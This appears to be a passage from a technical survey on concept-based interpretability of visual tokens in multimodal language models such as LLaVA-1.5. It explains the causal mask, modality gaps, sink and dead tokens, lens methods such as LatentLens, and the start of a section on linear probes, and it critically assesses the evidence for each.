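# Concept-Based Interpretability of Visual Tokens in Multimodal Language Models

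## Visual tokens, concepts and what an explanation would have to show

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text, and answers in text. It turns an image into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, and passes them through the same layers that process words. Concept-based interpretability is an attempt to explain what these vectors contain by describing each one, a list of several thousand numbers, as a combination of a few properties that a person can name, such as "dog", "black fur" or "running". Researchers first developed the approach for image classifiers and later applied it to multimodal language models. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts research on the internals of these models by level: tokens, embeddings (the vectors themselves), neurons, layers and whole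 architectures. Most work on concepts is at the embedding level.

### From photograph to word

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model. It combines CLIP, a vision encoder previously trained to match images with captions; Vicuna, a language model; and a small connector between them. The encoder takes a photograph, say of a dog, at 336 × 336 pixels, divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and produces one vector per patch, 576 in all. Patches exchange information freely inside the encoder, so the vector for the dog's ear already reflects some of the rest of the picture.

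The connector then converts each patch vector to the length that the language model works with. In LLaVA-1.5 it is a two-layer perceptron (two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them), and it treats every patch separately. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the step as $p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$, where $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$. The user's question, meanwhile, goes through an embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for every vocabulary item. The language model receives both kinds of vector in a single sequence

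$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_n],$$

and from here on nothing in the architecture distinguishes a visual token $p_i$ from a word token $e_j$.

Vicuna-7B has 32 layers. At each position in the sequence there is a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, give the update for position $p$ at layer $l$ as

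$$h^{p}_{(l+1)} = h^{p}_{(l)} + a^{p}_{(l)} + m^{p}_{(l)}.$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention, which computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and $m$ is the output of a small feedforward network (the MLP) that works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. Because layers add to a token's vector rather than overwrite it, information that the connector put into a visual token can still be there at layer 20, unless an earlier layer cancels it.

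At the last position of the prompt, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for every vocabulary item. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, of which "dog" has the highest. The model appends "dog" to the sequence as a new word token and repeats the process for the next word.

In the training objective that Krojer and colleagues set out, the loss counts only the words of the caption, so training never directly requires any of the 576 visual tokens to turn into a word at the last layer. No later attention step uses the vector at a visual position after the last layer, so it has no effect on the model's output. Multiplying a visual token by $W_U$ to see which word comes out therefore applies the matrix where training never applied it. The result may well be informative, but this has to be demonstrated.

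### The causal mask

In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The causal mask sets the score for position $i$ attending to position $j$ to $-\infty$ whenever $j > i$, so the softmax gives that pair a weight of exactly zero. If the image comes before the question, information can flow from the image to the question and from both to the answer, but not in reverse, as *What's in the Image?* (2024) explains. The visual tokens of the dog photograph are therefore identical whether the user then asks about the breed or the weather.

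The mask also applies among the visual tokens, which enter the sequence row by row. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes the resulting imbalance, in which later patches receive information from earlier ones but not the reverse. Inside the language model, a patch showing a dog's ear in the top left corner receives information from almost no other patches, while one showing a paw at the bottom right can draw on nearly the whole picture.

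Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured what happens when the question comes first. They used cosine similarity, the standard measure of how far two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert},$$

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, patch vectors from a prompt with the question last had an average cosine of 0.91 with those from the image alone, and the small difference came from the system message at the head of the prompt. With the question first the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the patches that moved most. The average shift is modest, then, and concentrated in some parts of the picture.

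Some models relax the causal mask. According to *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), PaliGemma lets all input positions, both image and task text, exchange information in both directions. A visual token in such a model may contain part of the question even when the question comes after the image, so a "dog" concept found in that token could have come from the text.

### Design choices that change what a visual token is

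The number of visual tokens varies widely. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports up to 2,880 for one image in a setup that encodes five groups of 576 separately, and 2,048 for a video of eight frames. (The wider term "perceptual token" covers vectors from images, video or audio.) DePALM, which Vallaeys, Shukor and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines for Data-efficient Perceptual Augmentation of LLMs* (2024), uses far fewer. Its connector appends a few learned query vectors to the encoder's output, runs everything through a small transformer and keeps only the vectors at the query positions. Vallaeys and colleagues used 32 of these, and the version that Parekh and colleagues studied has 10.

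The difference matters for interpretation because a visual token in LLaVA-1.5 corresponds to a known square of the image, while a compressed token in DePALM pools information from the whole image. With LLaVA-1.5, Parekh and colleagues could compute the inner product of a concept vector with each of the 576 tokens and draw the results as a heat map over the image. If a method finds "dog" in a DePALM token, there is no single patch to check the finding against.

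Training also affects what a shared concept can show. DePALM keeps its language model frozen, so the later layers process visual tokens with weights learned only from text. Any resemblance between visual and word tokens at the input must therefore come from the encoder and connector. LLaVA-1.5's training first uses about 558,000 image–text pairs to align visual features with the word-embedding space, then tunes the language model itself on a further 665,000 examples. Its layers may have learned to process images differently from text, so a shared concept is weak evidence of what the model had learned from text alone.

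Other models, called natively multimodal, have no attached encoder of this kind and train on images and text together from the start. Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models with attached encoders and left natively multimodal models for future work. In Flamingo, an older design, text positions attend to image features through separate cross-attention layers. The image features never enter the text sequence, so the residual stream has no visual tokens to interpret.

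### Concepts as directions

The working assumption behind most of this research is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. On this view a token vector is approximately a weighted sum,

$$h \approx \sum_k c_k u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the concept vector for, say, "black fur" and $c_k$, its activation, is how much of it the token contains. Parekh and colleagues trace the idea to Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. Those researchers collected examples of a concept, found the plane that separates their internal vectors from those of random examples, and took the direction across it as the concept.

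Single neurons, or single coordinates of the vector, are hard to interpret because a model has use for far more properties than it has coordinates. The vectors in OPT-6.7B, DePALM's language model, have 4,096 entries, and the visible world has more features than that. A model can represent extra properties by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. For example, three properties can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. If only the first property is present, the inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values recovers it. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero and none of the properties can be recovered, so the scheme works only when few properties occur together.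 Even then, the first coordinate is nonzero for all three properties, so it can't be labeled with any one of them.

Learned directions can also respond to more than their labels suggest. In a preliminary check, Parekh and colleagues hand-labelled 160 test images and examined four concept vectors they had extracted for the word "dog". They counted a concept as active when its activation exceeded half its maximum. The labels were correct for all the images that activated the "hot dog" vector, 93.3% for "black dog", 76% for brown dogs and 50% for bulldogs, whose vector also responded to toy dogs. Four vectors for one word is a small sample, but it shows that a label may describe only half of the images that activate a direction.

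Four families of method recur in this research:

- A lens describes an internal vector by its closest match among reference vectors for words, without any training.
- A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from internal vectors.
- A dictionary method learns a whole set of concept vectors from the data; semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders are the main variants.
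- An intervention changes the internal state, for example by deleting a concept vector or blocking attention, and records what happens to the output.

### Readable, used, shared

If one of these methods finds "dog" in a visual token, three different claims could follow. The concept is *readable* if an outside observer can recover it from the token. It is *used* if the model's answer depends on it. It is *shared* if word tokens carry the same concept vector. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, but papers on the subject tend to conflate them.

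Readability is the easiest to establish. Krojer and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study whether what their lens finds in a visual token affects the model's behaviour. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between the text and selected visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Performance stayed stable when they blocked the 90% of visual tokens with the weakest attention links to the text, but blocking the 10% with the strongest links cut performance on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, by more than half. A concept may therefore be readable in hundreds of patches whose direct connection to the text hardly matters. Those patches could still contribute indirectly, since other visual tokens could still attend to them.

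Null results are generally hard to interpret because image information can reach the answer indirectly. Abhinandan and colleagues cut the answer position's attention to the entire image at all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, in prompts with the question last, and accuracy stayed at 0.588. The model may still have used the image, because the question's tokens come after it and can already have picked up the relevant information.

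The same study seems to contain a case where concepts are readable in the visual tokens but the model does not use them. In one example with the question first, patches decoded to "adult", "chase" and "child", all terms from the question, but the model still answered wrongly. Across the NaturalBench test, question-first prompts scored 8.1 points lower than question-last ones. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the question improves the visual tokens but the answer does not benefit. However, cutting the image under question-first prompts lowered accuracy by 0.096, so the answer did depend on the visual tokens in some way. Their interventions also cut whole spans of text or image, not individual concepts. To show whether the model uses "chase", one would have to remove or add the "chase" vector itself and compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same size.

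Evidence that a model uses a concept vector also does not show that images and text share that vector. A model could use one vector for dogs in pictures and an unrelated one for the word "dog", with later layers that turn either vector into the output "dog".

### Four senses of "shared with words"

Krojer and colleagues list earlier studies of the "modality gap" between image and text embeddings, narrow cones in which vectors cluster, cross-modal concepts, and cross-modal circuits. These studies are all relevant to whether images and words share something, but they measure different things.

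Visual and word tokens might lie in the same region of the space, which is easy to measure by distance or cosine similarity. But closeness doesn't show whether the two groups represent concepts along the same directions. Write a visual token as $\mu_V + \sum_k c_k u_k$ and a word token as $\mu_W + \sum_k c_k u_k$, where $\mu_V$ and $\mu_W$ are the averages of the two groups. If the averages are far apart, the tokens form two separate clouds and a visual token's nearest neighbours will be other visual tokens, even though both groups share every concept vector $u_k$. Conversely, the clouds can overlap even if the two groups use different concept vectors.

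To test whether visual and word tokens encode a concept along the same direction, one can subtract the average visual token for brown dogs from that for black dogs, do the same with word tokens from sentences about those dogs, and compare the two differences. The subtractions cancel the offsets $\mu_V$ and $\mu_W$. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.2 would be far above chance, even though only 4% of one vector's squared length would lie along the other. Real token vectors spread unevenly over the space, which raises the chance level, so a fair baseline has to come from the model's own vectors.

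A single element of a learned dictionary might activate on both pictures of dogs and the word "dog". This is closer to what people usually mean by a shared concept, but it depends on the dictionary as well as the model. A large dictionary may split one direction into "dog in a picture" and "dog in a text", while a small one may merge two directions that are separate in the model. The bulldog vector that also responded to toy dogs is a reason for caution, because an element could respond to images for one reason and to words for another.

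**Same computation.** In the strongest sense, a concept is shared if later layers process it the same way whether it came from visual tokens or words. Shared directions do not guarantee this because the MLP is nonlinear. Adding the same $u_k$ to $\mu_V$ and to $\mu_W$ can give results on different sides of a threshold, and so activate different neurons. A direct test would take a concept vector found in visual tokens, insert it at a word position and check whether it shifts the output in the same way as the vector found in words. Even if it does, different attention heads and neurons could have produced the shift, so one would also have to trace the components in both cases.

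## Comparing visual tokens with word tokens directly

The simplest comparison needs no training or labels. It measures the direction and length of the vectors at image and text positions in each layer, and how much each layer changes them. Lenses go further by matching individual visual tokens to words. The vector measurements suggest that images and words are far apart inside the language model, but the newest lens matches most image patches to a fitting word.

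### Separate cones

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, fed images, video, audio and text into language models of up to 7 billion parameters, mainly Vicuna-7B, whose weights they kept frozen. In one set-up they trained a separate connector for each dataset, which compressed the output of an encoder with no text alignment into 10 tokens. In the other they trained a single connector on LLaVA-1.5's mixture of image tasks. For each example they averaged all the perceptual tokens at layer $l$ into one vector, averaged all the word tokens into another, and took the cosine:

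$$\mathrm{Sim}(P^l, T^l) = \cos(\hat P^l, \hat T^l), \qquad \hat P^l = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_i p^l_i, \quad \hat T^l = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_i t^l_i.$$

The average vectors from different images pointed in much the same direction, and so did those from different texts. But the cosine similarity between an image average and a text average in the residual stream was only about 0.1 in the first set-up and 0.15 in the second. Researchers call a group of vectors that point in roughly the same direction a narrow cone, and on this measure images and words occupy different cones. Video and audio tokens also had their own cones.

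Averaging tokens exaggerates the cone effect. Suppose every visual token is the sum of one common vector and an independent remainder, and the common vector accounts for 10% of the squared length. Two individual tokens then have a cosine of about 0.1, which is too low to count as a narrow cone. But if one averages 576 such tokens per image, the remainders mostly cancel, and the cosine between two images' averages rises to $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/576) \approx 0.98$. The true inflation is smaller because remainders within a real image are correlated, but Shukor and Cord report in an appendix that the cone effect weakened when they took the median over pairs of tokens. They concluded that only some of the tokens drive it. The averages mainly estimate the offsets $\mu_V$ and $\mu_W$, so they don't show whether images and words share concept vectors.

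Later measurements disagree about how general the cones are. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) projects image and text vectors onto the three directions along which they vary most. In models that take images as input tokens, it finds separate cones in the middle layers that merge by the final layers. In models that inject image features at every layer, the image and text vectors stay apart throughout. Vectors that are separate in the full space of several thousand dimensions can easily look merged in three, so the merging doesn't refute the earlier result. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) measures anisotropy, the degree to which vectors crowd into a few directions. The anisotropy of visual tokens follows a bell-shaped curve across the layers of LLaVA-NeXT but is low in every layer of OmniFusion, which has a more elaborate connector. Krojer and colleagues ran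 many experiments on anisotropy that they left out of their paper. In an appendix, the first author writes that he would no longer feel confident that the modalities occupy different narrow cones inside a language model.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the gap. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that the architecture causes it, because image vectors come from an encoder and a connector while word vectors come from an embedding table, and the two sources produce different distributions. On this argument, a natively multimodal model with one vocabulary removes the gap because it looks up both kinds of token in the same table. However, a shared table does not guarantee this, since the rows for image codes could still cluster separately from the rows for words.

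*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) instead relates the gap to "semantic density", roughly how much meaning a token has when it enters the model. A word token enters as an embedding looked up from a table, while a visual token has already passed through an encoder. In the paper's experiments, replacing visual tokens with the closest word embeddings increased early layers' attention to those positions. But the replacement changes much besides density, so the result is only suggestive.

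### Long vectors that change slowly

Perceptual tokens also tend to have larger norms than word tokens and to change less from layer to layer. Shukor and Cord found both differences for images, video and audio. Krojer and colleagues measured them for images in models with a frozen language model. By layer 4, a word token's cosine similarity with its own input vector had often fallen below 0.4, while visual tokens often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. Visual tokens often had norms ten to a hundred times as large as those of word tokens, because their values were larger across all coordinates, not just in a few outliers.

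The two observations are probably connected. A layer normalises a vector before processing it, so the update it adds is about the same size regardless of the vector's original length. An update of length 1, at right angles to the vector, turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 100 by only about half a degree.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this by multiplying visual tokens by 0.01 before they entered the language model. The shortened tokens changed across layers much as word tokens do, and the model's visual understanding got worse. Fan and colleagues infer that the connector learns to produce long vectors so that they pass through the shallow layers unchanged. But the language model was trained only on long visual tokens, so shrinking them a hundredfold might harm it simply because it wasn't trained on short ones.

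Visual tokens don't change slowly in all models, either. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, Krojer and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between visual tokens and their input vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers.

### Implicit alignment

Despite all these differences, a frozen language model can caption an image. Shukor and Cord attribute this to implicit multimodal alignment, their term for perceptual and word tokens becoming more similar although no training objective requires it. As the connector trained, its outputs grew more similar to word tokens at every layer of the language model. During inference, the cosine between the best-matching perceptual and word tokens rose with depth, especially in the middle layers. Within each layer, the two kinds of token were far more similar in the sublayer outputs than in the residual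 stream. After attention, their average cosine reached 0.45 in the set-up with one connector per dataset, compared with about 0.1 in the residual stream. In the LLaVA variant, the figures were 0.58 and 0.15.

The proposed explanation is that normalisation makes visual and word tokens comparable in length, and the sublayers then compute similar updates for both. Because each update is small relative to the running total in the residual stream, the two kinds of token would stay far apart there even as each layer moves them in similar directions. This is plausible, but attention could also produce a high cosine between averaged updates by writing some fixed component at every position regardless of content, so the cosine of 0.45 doesn't show that the updates share concepts.

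They also tested whether images and text use the same weights. They scored each weight by its size and the size of the activations passing through it, kept the top 50% or 70%, and measured the overlap between the sets for different tasks as their intersection divided by their union. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of image questions, 0.67 between image questions and audio captions, and 0.65 between image questions and text-only captions. This is above chance, since random sets would overlap by 0.33 when keeping 50% of the weights and by 0.54 when keeping 70%. However, the score depends partly on the weight's size, which is the same for every input, so even unrelated tasks would show some overlap. A more convincing test was to prune a model for one task by keeping only the weights selected for another. Captioning lost only about one point of CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions,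 when the weights were selected for visual question answering.

Shukor and Cord propose the alignment score as a rough predictor of task performance. They also consider poor alignment a main cause of hallucination, the description of objects that aren't in the image. Their evidence is a correlation across training checkpoints and four variants of LLaVA-1.5. Since alignment and accuracy both improve during training, the correlation across checkpoints is weak evidence of causation.

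### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Averages over an image also hide how much its tokens differ. Fan and colleagues clustered the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B at the input to the language model, grouping tokens whose cosine similarity with a chosen anchor token was at least 0.9. They then compared clusters across images, found that some were almost identical whatever the image showed, and used this comparison to sort the tokens into three classes.

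*Sink tokens* have nearly the same vector in every image. They are named after attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention but carry little content. Fan and colleagues distinguished two kinds. The first are patches whose vectors have a length above 75 in the last layer of the vision encoder. The centres of these groups had cosine similarities above 0.99 across 1,000 random images. The second kind arise in the language model and are identified by whether either of two particular coordinates exceeds 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. They start to behave as sinks after layer 2, where the MLP gives them almost the same direction as the beginning-of-sequence token. The language model largely ignores the first kind, so the definition fits them less well.

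*Dead tokens* form the largest cluster, about 30% of the total. They are also nearly constant across images, but they lie far from the word embeddings, and attention to them stays below 8% at every layer. *Alive tokens* are the remaining tokens, about 60% of the total.

Fan and colleagues tested the classes by deleting tokens from the input and running the model on 12 benchmarks that covered general questions, reading text, locating a described object, and resisting hallucination.

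| Tokens removed | General | Reading | Locating | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many others, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

The last row makes the experiment informative because it shows that deleting an equal number of other tokens does some damage. The damage is modest outside the locating tasks, and the hallucination score drops by less than a point. Visual tokens evidently duplicate one another a good deal, and a benchmark score that barely changes when alive tokens are removed is poor evidence that dead ones are empty. The stronger evidence is that dead tokens are the same in every image. Almost all of the improvement from removing dead tokens comes from the locating tasks.

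The three classes may also be specific to one family of models. LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same type of encoder, shows nearly identical clusters, and the dead tokens already stand out in the last few layers of CLIP. But Fan and colleagues report in an appendix that Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL have no such repetitive clusters. The 60% figure therefore describes LLaVA-1.5 and its encoder, and does not justify discounting 40% of the visual tokens in a newer model.

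### How much work the language model does on visual tokens

If alive tokens already carry their content when they enter the language model, the model may need to do little further processing on them. Fan and colleagues trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one in which attention did not update the visual tokens and one in which the MLP did not. Text could still attend to the image in both. General scores were 58.7 in one version and 57.8 in the other, compared with 58.7 for the original model, and hallucination scores rose slightly. Reading scores fell by 1.5 points in both versions. Scores on locating tasks fell most, from 54.0 to 37.2 in one version and 50.6 in the other. It is unclear which version had the larger drop. The main results attribute it to the loss of attention between visual tokens, but the detailed results in the appendix attribute it to the loss of the MLP updates.

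In a related experiment, Fan and colleagues trained models whose visual tokens skipped the first layers of the language model. The average score was 53.2 when the tokens entered at layer 4, 53.3 at layer 5 and 52.9 at layer 6, compared with 52.7 for the original model. The gain again came from the locating tasks. The average fell to 51.9 for entry at layer 8 and 51.3 at layer 10. Fan and colleagues say this supports injecting images into the middle of the network, partly because the length of alive tokens resembles that of word tokens in middle layers. But the best entry points are still early in a model of 32 layers, and the average is already below the original's at layer 8.

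All these models could adapt during training, so the results show that a model can *learn* to do without most internal processing of visual tokens, but not how much the original LLaVA-1.5 relies on it.

In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues tested how much information a single token holds. They made 70 images in which an object or a short piece of text fitted within one patch, and asked the model what it was, what colour it was and how many there were. Of the six objects that the model recognised, it also gave the right colour and number for five. They take this as evidence that one token can combine several attributes. But in one image, the model called the digit 9 green even after they recoloured it blue, and changed its answer only when they changed the surrounding colour. A correct answer about a patch may therefore come from neighbouring patches.

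### One procedure, three sets of reference vectors

None of the measurements so far gives a visual token a meaning in words. A lens does so in three steps, which Krojer and colleagues set out for all the methods they compare. Given a visual token $h$ and a set of reference vectors $r_j$, each with a description $d_j$:

1. compute a score $s_j = f(h, r_j)$ for every reference vector, usually the cosine;
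2. select the $k$ references with the highest scores;
3. return their descriptions.

The lenses differ mainly in the reference vectors they compare visual tokens with. EmbeddingLens, which is the same calculation as Fan and colleagues' EmbedLens, takes cosines with the input embeddings. LogitLens takes inner products with the unembedding matrix. Neo and colleagues (2025) and Jiang and colleagues (2025) used LogitLens to read visual tokens before intervening on them. LatentLens, introduced by Krojer and colleagues, uses word tokens in context, which it obtains by running a large collection of captions through the language model and storing the vectors produced at several layers.

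Suppose a patch shows a dog's ear and $k = 2$. With invented scores, and cosines throughout for simplicity, the three lenses might give:

| Reference vectors | Highest scores | Description returned |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | "furry" 0.12; "ank" 0.11; "dog" 0.09 | furry, ank |
| Unembedding matrix | "ness" 0.10; "ed" 0.08; "brown" 0.06 | ness, ed |
| Word tokens in context | "ear" in "a dog's floppy ear" 0.41; "fur" in "soft brown fur" 0.37; "ear" in "the ear of a dog" 0.30 | ear, fur (with their captions) |

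The first lens would have found "dog" with $k = 3$, so the choice of $k$ matters. In the last row, the two vectors for "ear" differ because of the causal mask. In "a dog's floppy ear", the word "ear" can attend to "dog", so its vector may contain information about the animal. In "the ear of a dog", "ear" can't attend to "dog" because "dog" comes later.

The example suggests a weakness in each of the older lenses. Input embeddings represent vocabulary items in isolation, and many of those items are fragments of words. LogitLens uses the unembedding matrix, which serves to predict the *next* word. When Krojer and colleagues applied LogitLens to a picture of printed text, a patch that LatentLens read as "couch" decoded to "potato", a likely continuation. Fan and colleagues also object that LogitLens can't show whether a meaning was already in the connector's output or whether the language model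 added it.

A lens can work even if images and words lie in separate cones. Write the visual token as $\mu_V + c$, where $c$ is what distinguishes this patch from the average one, and a reference vector as $\mu_W + r_j$. Their inner product is

$$(\mu_V + c)\cdot(\mu_W + r_j) = \mu_V\cdot\mu_W + c\cdot\mu_W + \mu_V\cdot r_j + c\cdot r_j.$$

The first two terms are the same for every reference, so they cannot affect the ranking. The last term is larger for references that share the patch's content, so the ranking can be right even when all the cosines are low. The third term raises the scores of words whose vectors point towards the average visual token, and these are the same words for every patch. Cosines also divide by length, but this adds nothing new if the references are about equally long. A lens will therefore probably return a mixture of specific words and generic ones, and subtracting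 the average visual token before scoring should suppress the generic ones.

### LatentLens on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues built nine of their 15 models themselves, joining each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) to each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connector, on detailed captions. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. They took their reference vectors from 2.99 million short captions in Visual Genome, a dataset of described image regions, and stored at most 20 vectors per vocabulary item at each of eight layers.

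For each of their own models, they drew 100 patches from 100 images and gave GPT-5 the top five words for each patch, along with the image and a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. GPT-5 could label a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what is in the box) or global (present elsewhere in the image). They counted a visual token as interpretable if at least one of the five words received any of these labels.

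Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens. In the nine purpose-built models, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% from the first layer to the last. The older lenses varied much more. LogitLens scored under 25% in the lower layers but 60–80% in the late layers of models built on OLMo, and EmbeddingLens ranged from under 20% with Qwen2 to as much as 62% with OLMo. Tuned Lens, which adds a trained correction to LogitLens at each layer, lowered the average with OLMo and CLIP from 34.3% to 25.2%, compared with 72.3% for LatentLens.

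Results varied more across the existing models. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D, 78% on Molmo-72B, and 55–62% on Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues leave explaining the last two models' low scores to future work. Size alone can't be the reason, since Molmo-72B is larger than either.

Variations in training had little effect on the overall share. With OLMo and CLIP, training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5 points. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix changed it by 0.2 points, so a linear map is evidently enough to bring the encoder's vectors close to suitable word tokens. The individual descriptions were less stable. After retraining with a different random seed, an average of only 2.5 of the top five words stayed the same, although the replacements were similar in meaning. The descriptions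 are therefore a rough indication of content, and their exact words are not very reliable.

### How demanding is the test?

The judge agreed reasonably well with Krojer and colleagues, who annotated 1,020 cases themselves. It matched their majority in 84.4% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. But this shows only that GPT-5 applies the criterion as they do, and the criterion is generous. If the five words were chosen at random and each had an independent one-in-five chance of receiving some mark, $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$ of visual tokens would count as interpretable without any information from the lens.

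For words drawn from the whole vocabulary, the true chance must be lower than that, since LogitLens scored only 7% with LLaMA3 and SigLIP. LatentLens draws its words from captions of photographs, whereas the full vocabulary contains fragments of code and many other items that could never describe a patch. Some of the advantage of LatentLens may therefore come from its restricted vocabulary rather than from context. Limiting EmbeddingLens to words that occur in the captions would separate the two explanations. With a random thousandth of the stored vectors, LatentLens still averaged 58% across three models, compared with 72% for the full set. This doesn't settle the matter, because it could mean either that the method is robust or that the judge accepts fairly general words.

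About 65% of the accepted words were concrete, 19% abstract and 16% global. Since the global words are the ones that describe things elsewhere in the image, accepting them is less of a problem than it might seem. These are shares of words, however, so one cannot simply subtract 16% from the headline figure. The abstract category looks weaker because its most frequent words, "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", would suit patches in almost any photograph.

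Krojer and colleagues report no control with shuffled words, in which the judge would see the five words retrieved for a patch from another image, in either the main text or the appendices. Two of their side experiments, both with OLMo and CLIP, give some idea of the acceptance rate to expect by chance. After only 100 steps of connector training, the judge accepted about 12% of visual tokens, which they call near-random. When they trained the connector to answer only "top" or "bottom" to questions about an object's position, a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside" were enough for the judge to accept about 38%, though some of those words may have been right, since the task concerned position.

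The same model's 72% after training on captions is substantially higher than that figure. The 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B might be no better than generic words would achieve, although that baseline could differ in those models.

A stricter criterion gives much lower figures. Fan and colleagues took patches inside the bounding boxes of labelled objects and counted how many had the object's annotated name among their top five words under EmbedLens. About 2% did at the input to the language model, and around 10% did after layer 7. Krojer and colleagues found that the older lenses, one of which is the same method as EmbedLens, typically made 11–35% of visual tokens interpretable in existing models. Requiring the exact name is too strict for a patch that shows only a paw or some fur, but accepting any word related to the picture is too lenient. The share of visual tokens whose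 top words name something specific in their own patch presumably lies between the results of these two criteria.

LatentLens found 55–62% of tokens interpretable on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and about 60% of LLaVA-1.5's tokens are alive. In several of the purpose-built models, most clearly two with CLIP, the highest cosines at layer 16 also formed two groups, one around 0.15–0.2 and one around 0.35–0.4, as if some tokens matched text well and others hardly at all. The similar percentages don't show that the interpretable tokens are the same ones that are alive. Testing that would require applying both methods to the same patches.

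### The Mid-Layer Leap

Since LatentLens stores word tokens from several layers, it can also show which layer's word tokens a visual token most resembles. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input are usually closest to word tokens from layers 8 to 16, rather than from the first layers as one might expect. They call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. From about layer 8 onwards, visual tokens matched word tokens from their own layer. All six existing models showed a similar pattern, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the leap was only to layer 4.

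Their explanation is that a word token needs several layers to gather context, whereas a visual token has already gathered it in the encoder. The visual token therefore enters the language model in a state that word tokens reach only in later layers, and it changes little after that. This fits the finding that trained models can let visual tokens skip the first few layers without hurting performance. It also places the alignment between images and text earlier than most previous work did. Fan and colleagues summarise that work, which includes studies with sparse autoencoders, as placing the alignment in the middle to late layers.

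Some of the leap may be an artefact. The stored vectors start at layer 1, so an exact match with the input embeddings was impossible, although EmbeddingLens makes that comparison separately and yields lower cosines. A bigger concern is that visual tokens from *every* layer of the model with Qwen2 and SigLIP were closest to word tokens from layer 16. In the LLaMA3 models, the closest word tokens also tended to come from a single layer throughout. Word tokens from such a layer may lie near the average visual token, and the nuisance term in the ranking would then select them whatever the patch contained. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few extreme coordinates dominated the cosines and found no systematic sign of it, but that check would miss an offset spread over all coordinates.

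### Readable, but perhaps not used

LatentLens is evidence that visual tokens are readable. To the extent that its descriptions are specific to a patch, it is also evidence that images and words encode some content along similar directions. It doesn't show whether the model uses that content. Krojer and colleagues tried to test this by setting some visual tokens to zero, for example either 30% of the interpretable ones or 30% of the uninterpretable ones, and comparing the effects on captions. They used cosine similarity as a stand-in for interpretability. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the researchers judged the results too preliminary to publish.

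Models with similarly interpretable visual tokens can differ widely in caption quality. DINOv2 learned from images alone, yet the visual tokens of models built on it were about as interpretable as those of models with CLIP or SigLIP. Captions from the DINOv2 models averaged 4.4 on a ten-point scale, against 6.8 for the others.

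## Probes trained to read visual tokens

A lens returns words, and someone then has to judge whether they fit the patch. With a probe, researchers decide in advance what to look for and label a set of images accordingly, for example by the colour of the main object. The model itself stays frozen while the probe learns to predict the labels. A linear probe computes

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \,(w_c^\top h + b_c),$$

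where $h$ is a visual token, $c$ runs over the possible labels, and training adjusts only the vectors $w_c$ and the offsets $b_c$.

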